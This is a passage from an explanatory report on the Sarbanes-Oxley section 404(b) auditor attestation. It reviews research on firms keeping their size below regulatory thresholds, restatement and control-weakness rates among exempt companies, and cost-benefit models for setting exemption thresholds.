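Because float depends on a single day's share price, a company gains from a low price on that day even if the price recovers in July. Gao and colleagues tested whether managers time bad news to lower the price on that day. They drew 200 company-quarters at random, half from non-accelerated filers and half from a comparison group, and sorted all 1,582 press releases by headline into good, bad and neutral news. On average, bad news made up 22.2 percent of the good and bad items. In the second quarter, after the threshold was introduced, that percentage rose by 28.9 percentage points among non-accelerated filers relative to the comparison group.

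A rise larger than the average is hard to accept as measured, and the estimate uses only 175 quarters of usable data. The design does address the most likely alternative explanation, that small companies tend to have weak second quarters. Gao and colleagues compared the second quarter with the third, non-accelerated filers with accelerated ones, and the years after 2003 with the years before 2002. To explain the result, a seasonal pattern would have to appear in only one class of filer and only after the threshold existed.

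Earnings followed a similar pattern. In the second quarter, non-accelerated filers became 5.4 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings per share than a year earlier, against an average of 50.6 percent. This result is only marginally significant, but their earnings rose more than usual in the third quarter, which suggests that managers had delayed some profit from the second quarter to the third. Companies usually announce second-quarter earnings after the measuring day, so the tactic works only if investors have some idea of the result beforehand. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that share prices tend to move ahead of earnings announcements.

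*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You, 2012) found the same kind of dip among 257 companies around the $75 million line. Their market value fell temporarily in the measuring quarter, while that of the control companies rose. The study also found that managers used accounting choices to report lower earnings, which led investors to expect less. An ordinary bad quarter is a less likely explanation, because it would not usually come just when the law measures market value and then wear off. General market conditions would have affected the control companies too.

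Nondorf and colleagues found that insiders bought more shares or sold fewer in the measuring quarter, while Gao and colleagues found that they sold more. Either can reduce float, because buying leaves fewer shares with outsiders and selling can push down the price. Suppose the manufacturer has 8 million outside shares at $9.40, for a float of $75.2 million. If a director buys 50,000 of them, the float falls to $74.7 million. But if other investors take the purchase as a good sign and the price rises by 4 cents, the float is back above $75 million. If the director sells 50,000 shares instead, outsiders hold 8.05 million, and a 1.5 percent fall in the price would bring the float to $74.5 million. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate by Seyhun that prices fall by about that much in the 50 days after insiders sell.

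Gao and colleagues argue that the results from Nondorf's group are hard to interpret because the sample mixes accelerated filers, who had little to gain from a lower float, with non-accelerated ones. Including companies without a motive would normally weaken a pattern, so the objection does little to undermine the finding of a temporary price dip. It matters more for the direction of the insider trades, where the evidence remains mixed. As the previous section reported, Ewens and colleagues saw no clear change in insider holdings below the threshold.

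The harm from avoidance also depends on which companies do it. Nondorf and colleagues found that avoidance was more likely where the chief executive had more power and less likely where monitoring was stronger. But Gao and colleagues, in their published version, found no evidence that companies stayed small to protect insiders' private benefits, and Dharmapala reached a similar result in the 2016 draft. These findings may be compatible, because a powerful chief executive who sincerely thinks the attestation is a waste of money can act on that view more easily than a closely monitored one.

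### Deciding who counts as an insider

A company can lower its float without changing its share price or anyone's holdings, because it decides which shareholders count as affiliates. The legal definition covers anyone who directly or indirectly controls the company and sets no ownership percentage. According to Dharmapala, companies typically treat holders of 10 percent or more as affiliates but sometimes use 5 percent.

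Suppose an investment fund owns 7 percent of the manufacturer, or 700,000 shares, and the company has always counted it as an outsider. At a share price of $9.40, the float is $75.2 million. If the company decides that a holder of this size has some control, only 7.3 million shares count, and the float drops to $68.6 million. Reclassifying the fund costs nothing and lowers the float far more than the director's trades did.

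Gao (2016), whose work Dharmapala summarizes, looked for this in 716 companies with a total market value between $75 million and $150 million from 2003 to 2006. The classification can matter for companies of this size, since a company worth less than $75 million in total cannot have a float above that amount. Gao used financial and ownership data to construct a benchmark float for each company and compared it with its reported float. Companies that Gao predicted would face higher section 404 costs counted more shares as held by affiliates.

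A gap between the benchmark and the reported float does not prove manipulation, because managers may know things that an ownership database would not show, such as that a holder of 6 percent chooses half the board. Honest differences of this sort should not grow with the expected cost of compliance. But they might if companies with complicated ownership also had complicated accounts that cost more to audit, so the result is strong circumstantial evidence of manipulation rather than proof.

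The finding also affects how to read the 4 percent drop in outside shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman calculated outside shares by dividing each company's reported float by its share price, so a shareholder whom the company has relabelled looks the same as one who has sold out. They also found that total shares outstanding fell among the companies nearer the line, so relabelling is unlikely to account for the whole drop, though it may account for some of it.

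### Borrowing instead of selling shares

A company that needs money can keep its float down by borrowing instead of selling shares. Say the manufacturer's float is $72 million and it needs $5 million for a new production line. Selling new shares to outside investors would raise its float to $77 million if the price holds, while a loan would leave it at $72 million.

Weber and Yang (2020) tested for this choice and described the results in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*. They studied only companies that raised outside money, of which 47 percent issued common stock and 53 percent issued debt. After Sarbanes-Oxley, non-accelerated filers became 19.1 percentage points less likely to choose stock, relative to accelerated filers. They also used more leases (up 1.8 points, from a base of 12 percent) and preferred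 stock (up 4.3 points, from 4.4 percent), neither of which adds to float.

This seems to conflict with Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, who did not find fewer share offerings, but the difference probably comes from the samples. They measured how often small companies in general sold shares, using data with known gaps, while Weber and Yang studied which source of funding companies chose when they were raising money anyway. Weber and Yang's result also fits Ewens and colleagues' finding that companies just below the threshold carried more debt once the rule applied.

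To account for the possibility that debt became cheaper for all small companies after 2002, Weber and Yang measure the change relative to accelerated filers. The result held when they used other control groups, other ranges around $75 million and other definitions of an issue. Accelerated filers may also have changed. If an auditor's opinion on their controls made investors more willing to buy their shares, they would have issued more stock, and the gap would have opened even if no company was trying to stay below $75 million. The preferred-stock result is some evidence against this explanation, because it shows companies choosing a kind of share that the law excludes from the float.

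Borrowing to stay small is much less wasteful than giving up the production line, but it has risks. According to Weber and Yang's post, smaller companies are already more likely to carry heavy debt and go bankrupt. A company with no steady income may also find no lender, and then it has to either accept the attestation or give up the investment.

### European private firms near disclosure thresholds

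This behavior might be specific to Sarbanes-Oxley, which small companies disliked from the start. Europe's private companies, whose shares don't trade on stock markets, provide a test. Most European countries require even private limited companies to publish some accounts, and to publish more as they grow. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) covers such companies in 12 countries from 2003 to 2011.

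These countries measure a firm's size by total assets, yearly sales and number of employees. A small firm normally moves up a class when it exceeds the limit on at least two of these for two years in a row. In several countries, including Germany and the UK, it must then publish an income statement, which lets competitors see how profitable it is. Many countries also require an audit above a certain size, often slightly different from the size at which firms must publish more, so Bernard and colleagues could estimate the effects of the two requirements separately.

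They collected 503,666 size figures within 2 percent of a threshold and compared how many fell just above it with how many fell just below. They estimate that at least 8 percent of firms that would have been just above an asset threshold moved below it to avoid publishing an income statement, and at least 4 percent to avoid an audit. The true rates are probably higher, because about two-thirds of the firms just above the asset threshold were still small on the other measures and did not have to publish an income statement anyway. Among firms for which the asset threshold determined whether they had to publish one, the rate was at least 24 percent (8 percent divided by one-third).

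The main worry with such counts is that firms might cluster at a figure for some unrelated reason. Bernard and colleagues could check this unusually well because governments repeatedly changed the thresholds. After the UK raised its asset limit from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in April 2009, firms clustered below the new limit and the cluster at the old one disappeared. In Italy, where crossing the threshold brought few new duties, they found no cluster in assets.

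Paperwork does not explain the disclosure result either, because these firms had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities anyway. Avoidance of disclosure is also clearly visible only from 2007, when an EU directive put company filings online and competitors no longer had to visit a local registry to read them. Avoidance of audits is visible before and after 2007.

Firms that kept their assets down did so by about 6.5 percent of the threshold on average. Bernard and colleagues did not observe how, but they describe the options and what each would cost:

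| Measure | Method | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Sell unpaid customer bills at a discount and use the money to repay debt | 3–4% of the bills sold |
| Employees | Pay existing staff for overtime | About 40% above normal pay in the UK |
| Employees | Hire temporary workers through an agency | Two to three times an employee's cost in Germany |
| Sales | Delay deliveries or give discounts | Annoyed customers or lower profit |
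| All three | Split the firm in two | Well over €20,000 in German fees, plus separate books every year |

For a British firm just over the limit in 2006, selling £182,000 of unpaid customer bills would have cost about £5,500 to £7,300, or 7 to 9 percent of a typical firm's yearly income. This is an estimate for one method and doesn't measure what firms actually spent. Turning away customers might have cost a firm more, while a firm that already planned to sell its bills would have had no extra cost.

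### Banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act imposed additional requirements on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which are much larger than the companies near the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that after the rules were announced, banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion and sped up as they crossed it.

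The banks slowed their growth mainly by taking in deposits more slowly. While they waited, their investment portfolios also grew more slowly and their return on assets fell. Ballew and colleagues found no sign that these banks made fewer small-business loans or charged more for loans. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that loans grew more slowly at banks just below the line than at smaller banks, but faster than at larger ones. Holding back therefore had a cost, though it is unclear how much of it fell on borrowers.

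Banks crossed the $10 billion threshold by buying other banks. A bank that grows from $9.8 billion to $10.1 billion takes on all the new duties for very little extra business, so it has reason to wait and then make a large jump. The banks that did so bought larger and riskier targets. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were below $10 billion at the end of 2016. A regulator who looked only for banks that stayed small would have found few of them and missed the threshold's effect on when banks grew and what they bought.

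The study period follows the financial crisis, which could also have affected bank growth. Ballew and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with 2003–2007 as the earlier period. In a stricter check that compared each bank only with itself over time, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out chance. The bank evidence is therefore weaker than the European evidence, where the clusters moved when the law changed.

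### What determines the method

Some firms held their size down in all three settings, so the behaviour is not unique to Sarbanes-Oxley. Their methods differed, partly because managers control some measures of size more than others. Managers can influence a share price only slightly, but they decide whether a shareholder with 7 percent is an affiliate. A bank can reduce its deposits only by taking in less money. The rule also prevents holding companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting their subsidiaries into pieces below $10 billion.

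Releasing bad news in June helps a firm stay under a limit only if the law measures its size on a single day. European law averages headcount over the year, so sending workers home in December achieves little. But it measures total assets at the year-end, so a firm can sell its unpaid customer invoices in the last week of December and let new ones build up in January. Since a firm moves up a class only after two years in a row over the limit, it may need to do this only every other year. Averaging and exit rules can make such tactics less effective, but they also make the law more complicated.

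How much firms manipulate their reported size depends partly on whether anyone checks it. Bernard and colleagues expect little outright misreporting in Europe because tax authorities examine the same accounts. About a fifth of German manufacturers undergo a tax audit in a given year, and false accounts can bring up to three years in prison. US companies report their float on the cover of the annual report, outside the financial statements that the auditor examines, and the definition of an affiliate leaves them room for judgment. That may help explain why relabelling turned up in the US, although of these researchers only Gao (2016) set out to measure it.

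If a regulator closes off the easy methods, some firms will probably cross the threshold, and others will turn to methods that disrupt their business more. If the manufacturer can no longer relabel its 7 percent shareholder, it may pay for the attestation or put off the new production line. Stricter counting would then leave fewer companies below the threshold, but more of those that remained would be giving up real business to stay there.

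## Misstatements and weak controls among exempt companies

Few companies limit their size to stay exempt. Dharmapala estimated that even in the peak years there were about 21 extra companies a year just below the $75 million threshold, while the SEC counted 3,099 non-accelerated filers in 2024. The size of the coverage gap therefore depends mostly on companies that never tried to stay small, and on how often their accounts are wrong.

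In its 2026 proposal, the SEC published two measures for each class of filer. The first is the share of companies whose managers report at least one material weakness at year-end, which requires them to call the company's controls ineffective. The second is the share that later restated a year's accounts to correct a material error.

| Measure | Large accelerated | Accelerated | Non-accelerated | Emerging growth |
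|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective controls, yearly average 2021–2024 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% | – |
| Ineffective controls in all four years | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% | – |
| Material restatements of accounts for 2021–2023, yearly average | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 14.7% |

The 14.7 percent restatement rate for emerging growth companies is high in large part because of 2021, when it was 31.4 percent. It fell to 9.6 and then 7.9 percent in the next two years. In April 2021, SEC staff issued a statement on how blank-cheque companies, which raise money on the stock market before looking for a business to buy, should account for warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), exempt companies made 77 percent of all restatements in 2021, and 60 percent of those came from blank-cheque companies. Even without that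 year, emerging growth companies restate more often than any other class.

Weak controls at exempt companies also tend to last. Of the non-accelerated filers that reported ineffective controls in 2024, 69 percent had done so for at least four years running, compared with 30 percent of accelerated filers. Munsif and Singhvi (2014) found a similar difference among companies that disclosed a material weakness in 2008. A year later, 77 percent of the accelerated filers reported no material weaknesses, compared with about 30 percent of the non-accelerated filers.

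Non-accelerated filers report weak controls about 2.7 times as often as accelerated filers, but they restate their accounts only about 1.1 times as often. If a weak control were equally likely to lead to a restatement in both groups, the two ratios would be about the same.

The two ratios cover slightly different companies, because the SEC excluded emerging growth companies from the two middle classes for restatements but apparently not for controls. Emerging growth companies made up 39 percent of non-accelerated filers and 17 percent of accelerated filers in 2024. A rough correction adds them back in those proportions and uses only 2022 and 2023 to avoid the blank-cheque problem. This gives restatement rates of about 7.0 percent for non-accelerated filers and 5.8 percent for accelerated filers. The ratio rises to 1.2, still far below the 2.7 for controls. Restatement rates were also similar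 in 2014–2016, when SEC figures reproduced by GAO put material restatements at 2.5 percent a year for non-accelerated filers and 2.7 percent for accelerated filers, again without emerging growth companies.

### Why so few restatements?

Many non-accelerated filers have little or no revenue, so their accounts may offer fewer chances for errors such as recording a sale in the wrong year. When the SEC prepared its 2020 exemption, it compared accelerated filers with less than $100 million in revenue to those with more. For the years 2014–2018, 1.3 percent of the low-revenue companies restated their accounts because of errors in recording revenue, compared with 3.3 percent of the others. For errors in inventory and the cost of sales, the rates were 0.8 and 1.8 percent. Only errors involving debt and warrants were about equally common in both groups. Nearly all these companies had to have an attestation,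 so the difference is unlikely to come from the level of outside scrutiny.

But those counts include minor corrections. The SEC's figures for material restatements alone show a much smaller difference in 2014–2016. Low-revenue non-accelerated filers restated at an average rate of 3.2 percent a year, and those with more revenue at about 3.8 percent. Simple accounts may therefore lower the restatement rate of exempt companies by about a sixth, but reconciling 2.7 with 1.1 would require a reduction of more than half.

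Another possibility is that many of the errors go unnoticed. When the manufacturer in the earlier example books $5 million of January's orders in December, it overstates this year's sales by $5 million and understates next year's by the same amount. By the end of the second year, the two-year total is correct, and if no one has noticed the error, the company will never restate its accounts. Counts of restatements omit these errors, just as counts of AI incidents omit failures that nobody noticed.

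If exempt companies made material errors 2.7 times as often as accelerated filers, each of their errors would have to be only about two-fifths as likely to be discovered to produce the restatement rates in the table. That is a large difference, given that an independent auditor examines the financial statements of both groups. It is not impossible, but no one can check it directly because there is no data on undiscovered errors.

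Many material weaknesses may also do little damage, because the errors they could let through may never happen. In 2017, about 80 to 85 percent of low-revenue companies that had no attestation and reported ineffective controls reported at least one weakness in staffing. In a company with a dozen employees, the same person may enter payments and approve them. The usual fix is to hire another accountant, but managers of a company with no revenue may decide to live with the weakness. This would explain why so many exempt companies report ineffective controls year after year without restating their financial statements.

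Such weaknesses are linked to a higher risk of fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) found that companies with a material weakness were 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud come to light within three years. The average for all companies was 1.6 percent, so this is a large increase in a small risk, and the great majority of companies with weak controls still had no known fraud.

The ratio of 2.7 may overstate the underlying difference in controls, because managers report on their controls as of the last day of the year and need not report a weakness that they find and repair by then. If an auditor tells the manufacturer in August that nobody is checking the invoices, the company can hire a clerk, show that the check works again and report effective controls in December. An exempt company with the same problem may not discover it until January. The SEC warns that the rates for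 the two accelerated classes may therefore understate how often those companies had a weakness at some point. Such repairs are a benefit of the attestation, but they widen the difference in reported rates.

Several of these explanations probably apply together. Lasting staff shortages probably explain much of the high rate of weak controls, and simple financial accounts probably explain a small part of the low rate of restatements. It is unknown how much undiscovered errors contribute to that low rate.

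### What auditors add to managers' own reports

None of these rates measures the effect of the exemption, since small, young and loss-making companies tend to have weaker controls anyway. Attestation also raises the reported rate of weaknesses when auditors find problems that managers had missed, and lowers it when managers repair controls because they expect an auditor to test them. Both effects could be large and still leave the reported rate unchanged.

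In 2011, the SEC's staff reviewed the early research and concluded that auditors' testing had generally led accelerated filers to disclose weaknesses that their managers had not previously disclosed. They also concluded that the attestation seemed to make disclosures about controls more informative and to improve financial reporting. In some of the evidence, restatements by companies that had declared their controls effective were 46 percent more common among companies with only a management report than among those that also had an attestation.

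Today's filings can't show which weaknesses the auditor found. In its data for 2021–2024, the SEC found that managers and auditors disagreed about whether controls were effective in only two cases. They agree because the auditor tells management about a weakness before either publishes a report.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated how often exempt companies wrongly reported effective controls from 2007 to 2014. They used traits that go with weak controls, such as losses and late filings, to predict which exempt companies had weaknesses despite reporting none. They then looked at what companies reported once they grew into accelerated status and an auditor tested their controls. By this method, 9.3 percent of non-accelerated filers wrongly called their controls effective. An auditor's attestation would have corrected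 the reports of 38 percent of these companies, or 3.5 percent of all non-accelerated filers.

The attestation also seems to lead companies to fix weak controls. Of the companies that had reported a material weakness while exempt, 62.5 percent fixed it when they became accelerated filers. Some would probably have done so anyway, since growing companies hire more accountants.

Ge and colleagues estimate that companies that left their hidden weaknesses unrepaired earned a total of $719 million less than they otherwise would have. They also estimate that investors' ignorance of the weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. All exempt companies shared in audit-fee savings of $388 million over the same years, while the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported.

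The two losses should not be added together. The $719 million is lost output, if weak controls caused it. The $935 million is a fall in value that came late, and the delay mainly moved money from people who bought the overpriced shares to people who sold them. Some of that fall may also reflect the poor earnings already counted in the $719 million. Ge and colleagues estimated the $719 million by comparing suspected misreporters with exempt companies that had disclosed and fixed their weaknesses. Managers who disclose and fix weak controls may also run the rest of the business better, so weak controls may not explain the whole difference.

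Auditors also miss many weak controls. GAO reviewed a study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Only 34 percent of them had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors gave the other 66 percent a favourable opinion and revised it after the problem became public. The attestation is therefore a poor warning of restatements, but these figures don't show that it prevents few errors, because the study leaves out companies that avoided a restatement when an auditor's testing led them to fix a control in time.

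### What happened after the 2020 exemption

Before the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in revenue, it estimated that the share of them with ineffective controls would rise over time from about 9 to about 24 percent. Using a figure from Ge and colleagues, it expected a further 3.5 percent to wrongly report that their controls were effective. It also expected the restatement rate to rise by about 2 percentage points, and the rate of material restatements by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

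McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, last revised November 2024) examined what followed the exemption in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose the share of companies with ineffective controls rose from 10 to 16 percent among newly exempt companies, and from 10 to 15 percent among companies with slightly more than $100 million in revenue. The estimated effect of the exemption would be one percentage point, because the other five would probably have occurred without it.

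They found no evidence that the newly exempt companies did worse than those just over the revenue line. Material weaknesses and misstatements did not become relatively more common, and abnormal accruals did not rise. Accruals are the part of profit that comes from bookkeeping estimates and timing rather than cash received or paid. Researchers treat accruals that are larger or smaller than expected given the company's circumstances as abnormal, and as a sign that managers may be adjusting profits.

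McCallen and colleagues found that exempted companies rarely paid for an attestation voluntarily, so their result can't be due to companies continuing to buy attestations. The result is good evidence against the SEC's forecast of a 15-point rise, at least for the first few years, because a change that large should be easy to detect.

It is much weaker evidence about material restatements. Among the 358 companies the SEC first expected to exempt, an increase of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points means one to three more restating companies a year, which ordinary variation would easily hide. Any effect may also take years to appear. Companies that had paid for an attestation until 2019 already had working controls, which may weaken slowly as staff leave and systems change, and an error made in 2023 may not come to light until 2026. The design also depends on nothing else having affected the two groups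 differently, but the exemption took effect in the same months as the pandemic.

Four accounting professors had objected to the plan in a 2019 letter to the SEC. They pointed out that the agency had counted restatements without considering their size, had quantified the costs of the attestation but not its benefits, and had not looked at past fraud among the companies concerned. By their preliminary count, 11 of the companies the SEC meant to exempt announced restatements in 2018. The restatements removed more than $65 million of reported net income, and shareholders lost more than $294 million. The exemption would save the 358 companies about $75 million in total.

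The professors were right that a count of restatements treats a $50,000 correction and a $20 million one alike, but their figures don't show what the attestation prevents. The requirement still applied to these companies when the SEC proposed exempting them, so the 11 restatements happened in spite of it. Using the $294 million as an argument for the attestation requires knowing how many more such cases there would be without it. Part of the loss was also a return to a correct price, since investors had been paying for profits that didn't exist.

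### Companies on either side of $75 million

The companies in the 2020 study had floats of up to $700 million, and their controls had recently been tested. Most small exempt companies never had an attestation, so the $75 million threshold provides better evidence about them.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) treats the first years of the law as a quasi-experiment, comparing similar companies on either side of a size threshold set by the rules. US companies with a public float under $75 million could delay all of section 404, while foreign companies under $700 million could delay only the auditor's attestation. The US comparison therefore measures the combined effect of management's assessment and the attestation, and the foreign comparison helps to separate the effect of the attestation.

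Iliev found that Section 404 made companies report more conservative earnings, meaning that managers were slower to count uncertain gains as profit. The rule also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Conservative accounts are not always more accurate, since a company can also understate its profit. But Congress had acted after scandals over inflated profits, so the change in reporting was in the direction it wanted.

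The effect of the auditor's check is easier to isolate from 2007 onward, because management at both exempt and non-exempt companies then had to assess the company's controls.

The four researchers who studied the 2020 exemption had earlier tested the effect of the $75 million cutoff, using data for 2004 to 2015. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above a cutoff with companies just below it. Researchers using this method assume that the two groups are otherwise alike and attribute any sudden jump at the cutoff to the rule. The sample covered companies with $25 million to $125 million in public float.

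They needed a fuzzy design because crossing $75 million makes an attestation much more likely but not certain. A company at $70 million may still need one if it has been above the line before, and a few exempt companies choose to have one. The method allows for this by dividing the change in the outcome at the line by the change in the share of companies with an attestation. If 20 percent of companies just below the line have an attestation and 80 percent of those just above do, crossing the line changes the status of only 60 percent of companies. A drop of 0.6 percentage points in the restatement rate at the line would then imply that an attestation lowers the rate by one percentage point (0.6 ÷ 0.6).

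Once managers had to report on controls whether or not an auditor attested to them, companies with an attestation were slightly less likely to disclose control deficiencies than those without. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the auditor's test leads companies to put more into their controls, but they found no evidence of fewer restatements or smaller abnormal accruals at these companies. They also found that managers' reports of deficiencies were no less informative about later restatements when no auditor had checked them. Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson (2019) found that, among companies worth less than $150 million between 2007 and 2013, those with an attestation had more material misstatements and lower-quality earnings than those without.

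That last result probably doesn't mean that attestations cause errors. Auditors who test controls may find more of the existing errors, which raises the number of known misstatements. Some of these companies also chose to have an attestation, perhaps because they had complicated accounts. The SEC mentions a third possibility, that the quality of control audits fell for a time after 2007. Differences in how many errors are found also affect the regression discontinuity study. If an attestation prevents some errors and exposes others, the number of restatements may barely change. Abnormal accruals are a useful second measure because they don't depend on anyone finding an error, but they are only a rough guide to whether the accounts are wrong.

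Restatements are also rare, which makes moderate effects hard to detect. With 1,000 yearly reports on each side of the line and a restatement rate of about 5 percent, the difference between the two sides would have a standard error of about one percentage point. If the attestation cut restatements by a fifth, from 5 percent to 4, a study of that size would usually fail to distinguish the effect from chance, and a fuzzy design would be even less precise.

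Bunching weakens the assumption that companies on the two sides of the line are alike. Dharmapala estimates that about one in eight companies between $66 million and $75 million was there because of the line. If those companies were hiding something, misstatements would be more common just below $75 million, and the attestation would look more effective than it is. The researchers found no benefit, so this bias cannot explain their result. But well-run companies that consider the attestation a waste of money may also stay below the line, and their good accounts could explain the result by concealing a real benefit.

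### Near the line and far from it

For companies with floats around $75 million, the evidence is fairly consistent. An outside auditor gets some managers to disclose and repair weak controls, but since 2007 no comparison of companies just above and below that threshold has found that this makes published accounts more reliable. A large effect is therefore unlikely, though these comparisons could have missed a one-fifth reduction in material restatements or a few very costly frauds. Evidence from the 2020 exemption supports the same conclusion for companies with revenue near $100 million, but it covers a short period.

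A regression discontinuity estimate applies only at the cutoff, and many exempt companies are far below it. More than a tenth of all companies that filed annual reports in 2024 had total assets of $5 million or less. An auditor would find more weak controls at such companies than at one with a float of $74 million, so an attestation might do more good there. It might also do less, because about two in five non-accelerated filers already tell investors that their controls don't work, and an auditor who confirmed it would add little. A company that can't afford a second accountant won't hire one even if an auditor recommends it. Ge and colleagues cover non-accelerated filers in general, but they inferred the effect of auditors from companies that had grown past the cutoff. A company whose assets stay at $5 million for ten years may respond quite differently.

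The findings are also hard to apply to large companies. Under the SEC's 2026 plan, 1,596 companies would no longer be required to get the attestation, and 964 of them are large accelerated filers. The SEC expects auditors' tests to uncover fewer weak controls at these companies, partly because more analysts and large investors follow them. It also concedes that their controls may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them. If so, today's low rates of weakness would understate the effect of ending those tests.

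Errors at large companies would also cost investors more. If a restatement takes 10 percent off the share price, outside investors lose $7.5 million at a company with a float of $75 million and $150 million at one with a float of $1.5 billion. An increase in restatements too small for any of these studies to detect could therefore cost investors a good deal at the companies that the plan would newly exempt.

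## Compliance costs against the harm left uncovered

An exemption that lets some errors through can still be good policy, because the check it removes costs money. The usual case for exempting small companies is that a rule costs them almost as much as it costs large ones but prevents much less harm when applied to them. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, turned this argument into a simple model of regulation in general, from pollution limits to securities law.

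### The fixed-cost argument

Bradford, a law professor, assumes that a rule does more good than harm when every firm has to follow it, and asks whether exempting the smallest firms would make it better still. Part of the cost of complying is the same for every firm, because someone has to read the rule, write new procedures and train the staff whether the firm sells $5 million of goods a year or $500 million. The benefit depends on how much activity the rule covers. Accurate accounts are worth more to investors with $500 million at stake than to investors with $5 million, and they are worth nothing if nobody has invested. Below some size, the fixed cost alone must exceed the benefit.

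In the simplest version, a firm pays a fixed cost *F* plus an amount α for each unit of its size, and the rule produces a benefit β for each unit. Exempting the firm makes sense if *F* + α × size is greater than β × size, or in other words if:

size < *F* ÷ (β − α)

Suppose an attestation costs $120,000 a year plus $400 per $1 million of public float, and prevents $2,000 of losses per $1 million. The right threshold is then $120,000 ÷ ($2,000 − $400), or $75 million.

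| Public float | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $128,000 | $40,000 |
| $75 million | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $300 million | $240,000 | $600,000 |

The threshold depends heavily on the benefit, which is also the hardest of the three numbers to measure. It rises to $200 million if the attestation prevents only $1,000 of losses per $1 million of float, and falls to about $33 million if the attestation prevents $4,000.

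### Objections to the premises

Most studies support the premise that compliance has a large fixed cost. Bradford cites an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms. But firms that report their own costs have a reason to exaggerate them, and many small firms were exempt from some of the rules, which makes their costs hard to compare with those of large firms. Brock and Evans found no substantial cost advantage for large firms in controlling pollution, though they suspected that exemptions had hidden one. If a rule has no fixed cost, the argument for exempting small firms may fail, because regulating even a tiny firm could then produce more benefit than cost.

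Exempting small firms can be a mistake even when each firm's compliance cost exceeds the benefit, because the firms may be able to merge and share the fixed cost. In one of Bradford's examples, complying costs each of five small firms $100 and produces a benefit of $90 per firm. If they could merge for $50, and the merged firm could comply for $350, the total cost would be $400 and the benefit $450. Similarly, the fact that a rule would put a small firm out of business does not by itself justify an exemption, because the harm the rule prevents may be greater than the value of what the firm produces.

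Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that section 404(b) may reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young companies, whatever their size. If so, a young company with a float of $300 million could lose more from the attestation than an old one with a float of $80 million, and no single float threshold would be right for both.

The legal scholar Richard Pierce raises a more serious objection to the premise about benefits. He argues that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that this affects only where the threshold should be. The benefit of regulating a firm approaches zero as its size does, but the fixed cost stays the same, so an exemption must still be worthwhile below some size.

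The reply is correct, but the threshold may move a long way. Suppose the costs are the same as in the example above, but the benefit grows with the square root of float, at $30,000 × √(float in millions). The benefit at a company with a float of $225 million is still $450,000, but the right threshold falls from $75 million to about $18 million. Two regulators could therefore agree on the benefit at a mid-sized company and still set thresholds that differ by a factor of about four.

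Bradford's reply also requires the benefit to fall to zero as measured size does. That happens if the law measures the harmful activity itself, such as tons of pollution, but may not if it measures something else. Bradford notes that an elevator for disabled people usually does more good in a building with 10,000 visitors a day than in one with two, but that this could be false if both visitors are disabled.

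Finally, exemptions have costs, because regulators have to police the threshold, firms have to work out which side they are on, and some firms waste money staying below it. If these costs came to $20,000 for each exempt company in the example, the right threshold would fall from $75 million to $62.5 million. Bradford accepts that any exemption could be a mistake if these costs were high enough. They are probably modest for section 404(b), since few companies cluster just below the threshold.

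### What an attestation costs

Companies do not report the price of an attestation separately, because one auditor examines the accounts and the controls together for a single fee. In 2019, the SEC estimated the total cost of an attestation at $210,000 a year per company.

GAO measured how companies' audit fees changed when they lost the exemption. It identified 539 companies that first became subject to the requirement between 2020 and 2022 and had not already been complying voluntarily, then found the fees for 98 of a random sample of 102. Total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year the exemption ended, compared with $80,000 the year before and $47,000 the year after.

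Companies often lose the exemption because they have grown, so part of the increase in audit fees would have happened anyway. If ordinary growth adds $47,000 to $80,000 a year, the attestation accounts for roughly $140,000 to $170,000 of the increase. The $140,000 figure may be too low, because some companies pay their auditors to test controls in advance, which raises their fees the year before they lose the exemption. Controlling for revenue, GAO found that companies paid 19 percent more without the exemption, but it cautions that the sample does not represent all public companies.

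Academic estimates are lower. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), whom the SEC cites, found that the attestation raised audit fees by 8.8 percent, or about $100,000 a year. Ge and colleagues put the increase at $73,165 for companies worth less than $300 million. Neither figure includes the cost of consultants or staff time. Lewis and White (2023) included both and estimated about $800,000, but they had answers from at most seven biotechnology companies.

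The SEC's figure of $210,000 is a plausible total for companies near the present thresholds. GAO's analysis of a 2013 survey suggests that auditors' fees make up almost half of what companies spend on section 404, so a fee of $100,000 would mean a total of a little over $200,000. But some of that total pays for management's own assessment, which exempt companies must also do.

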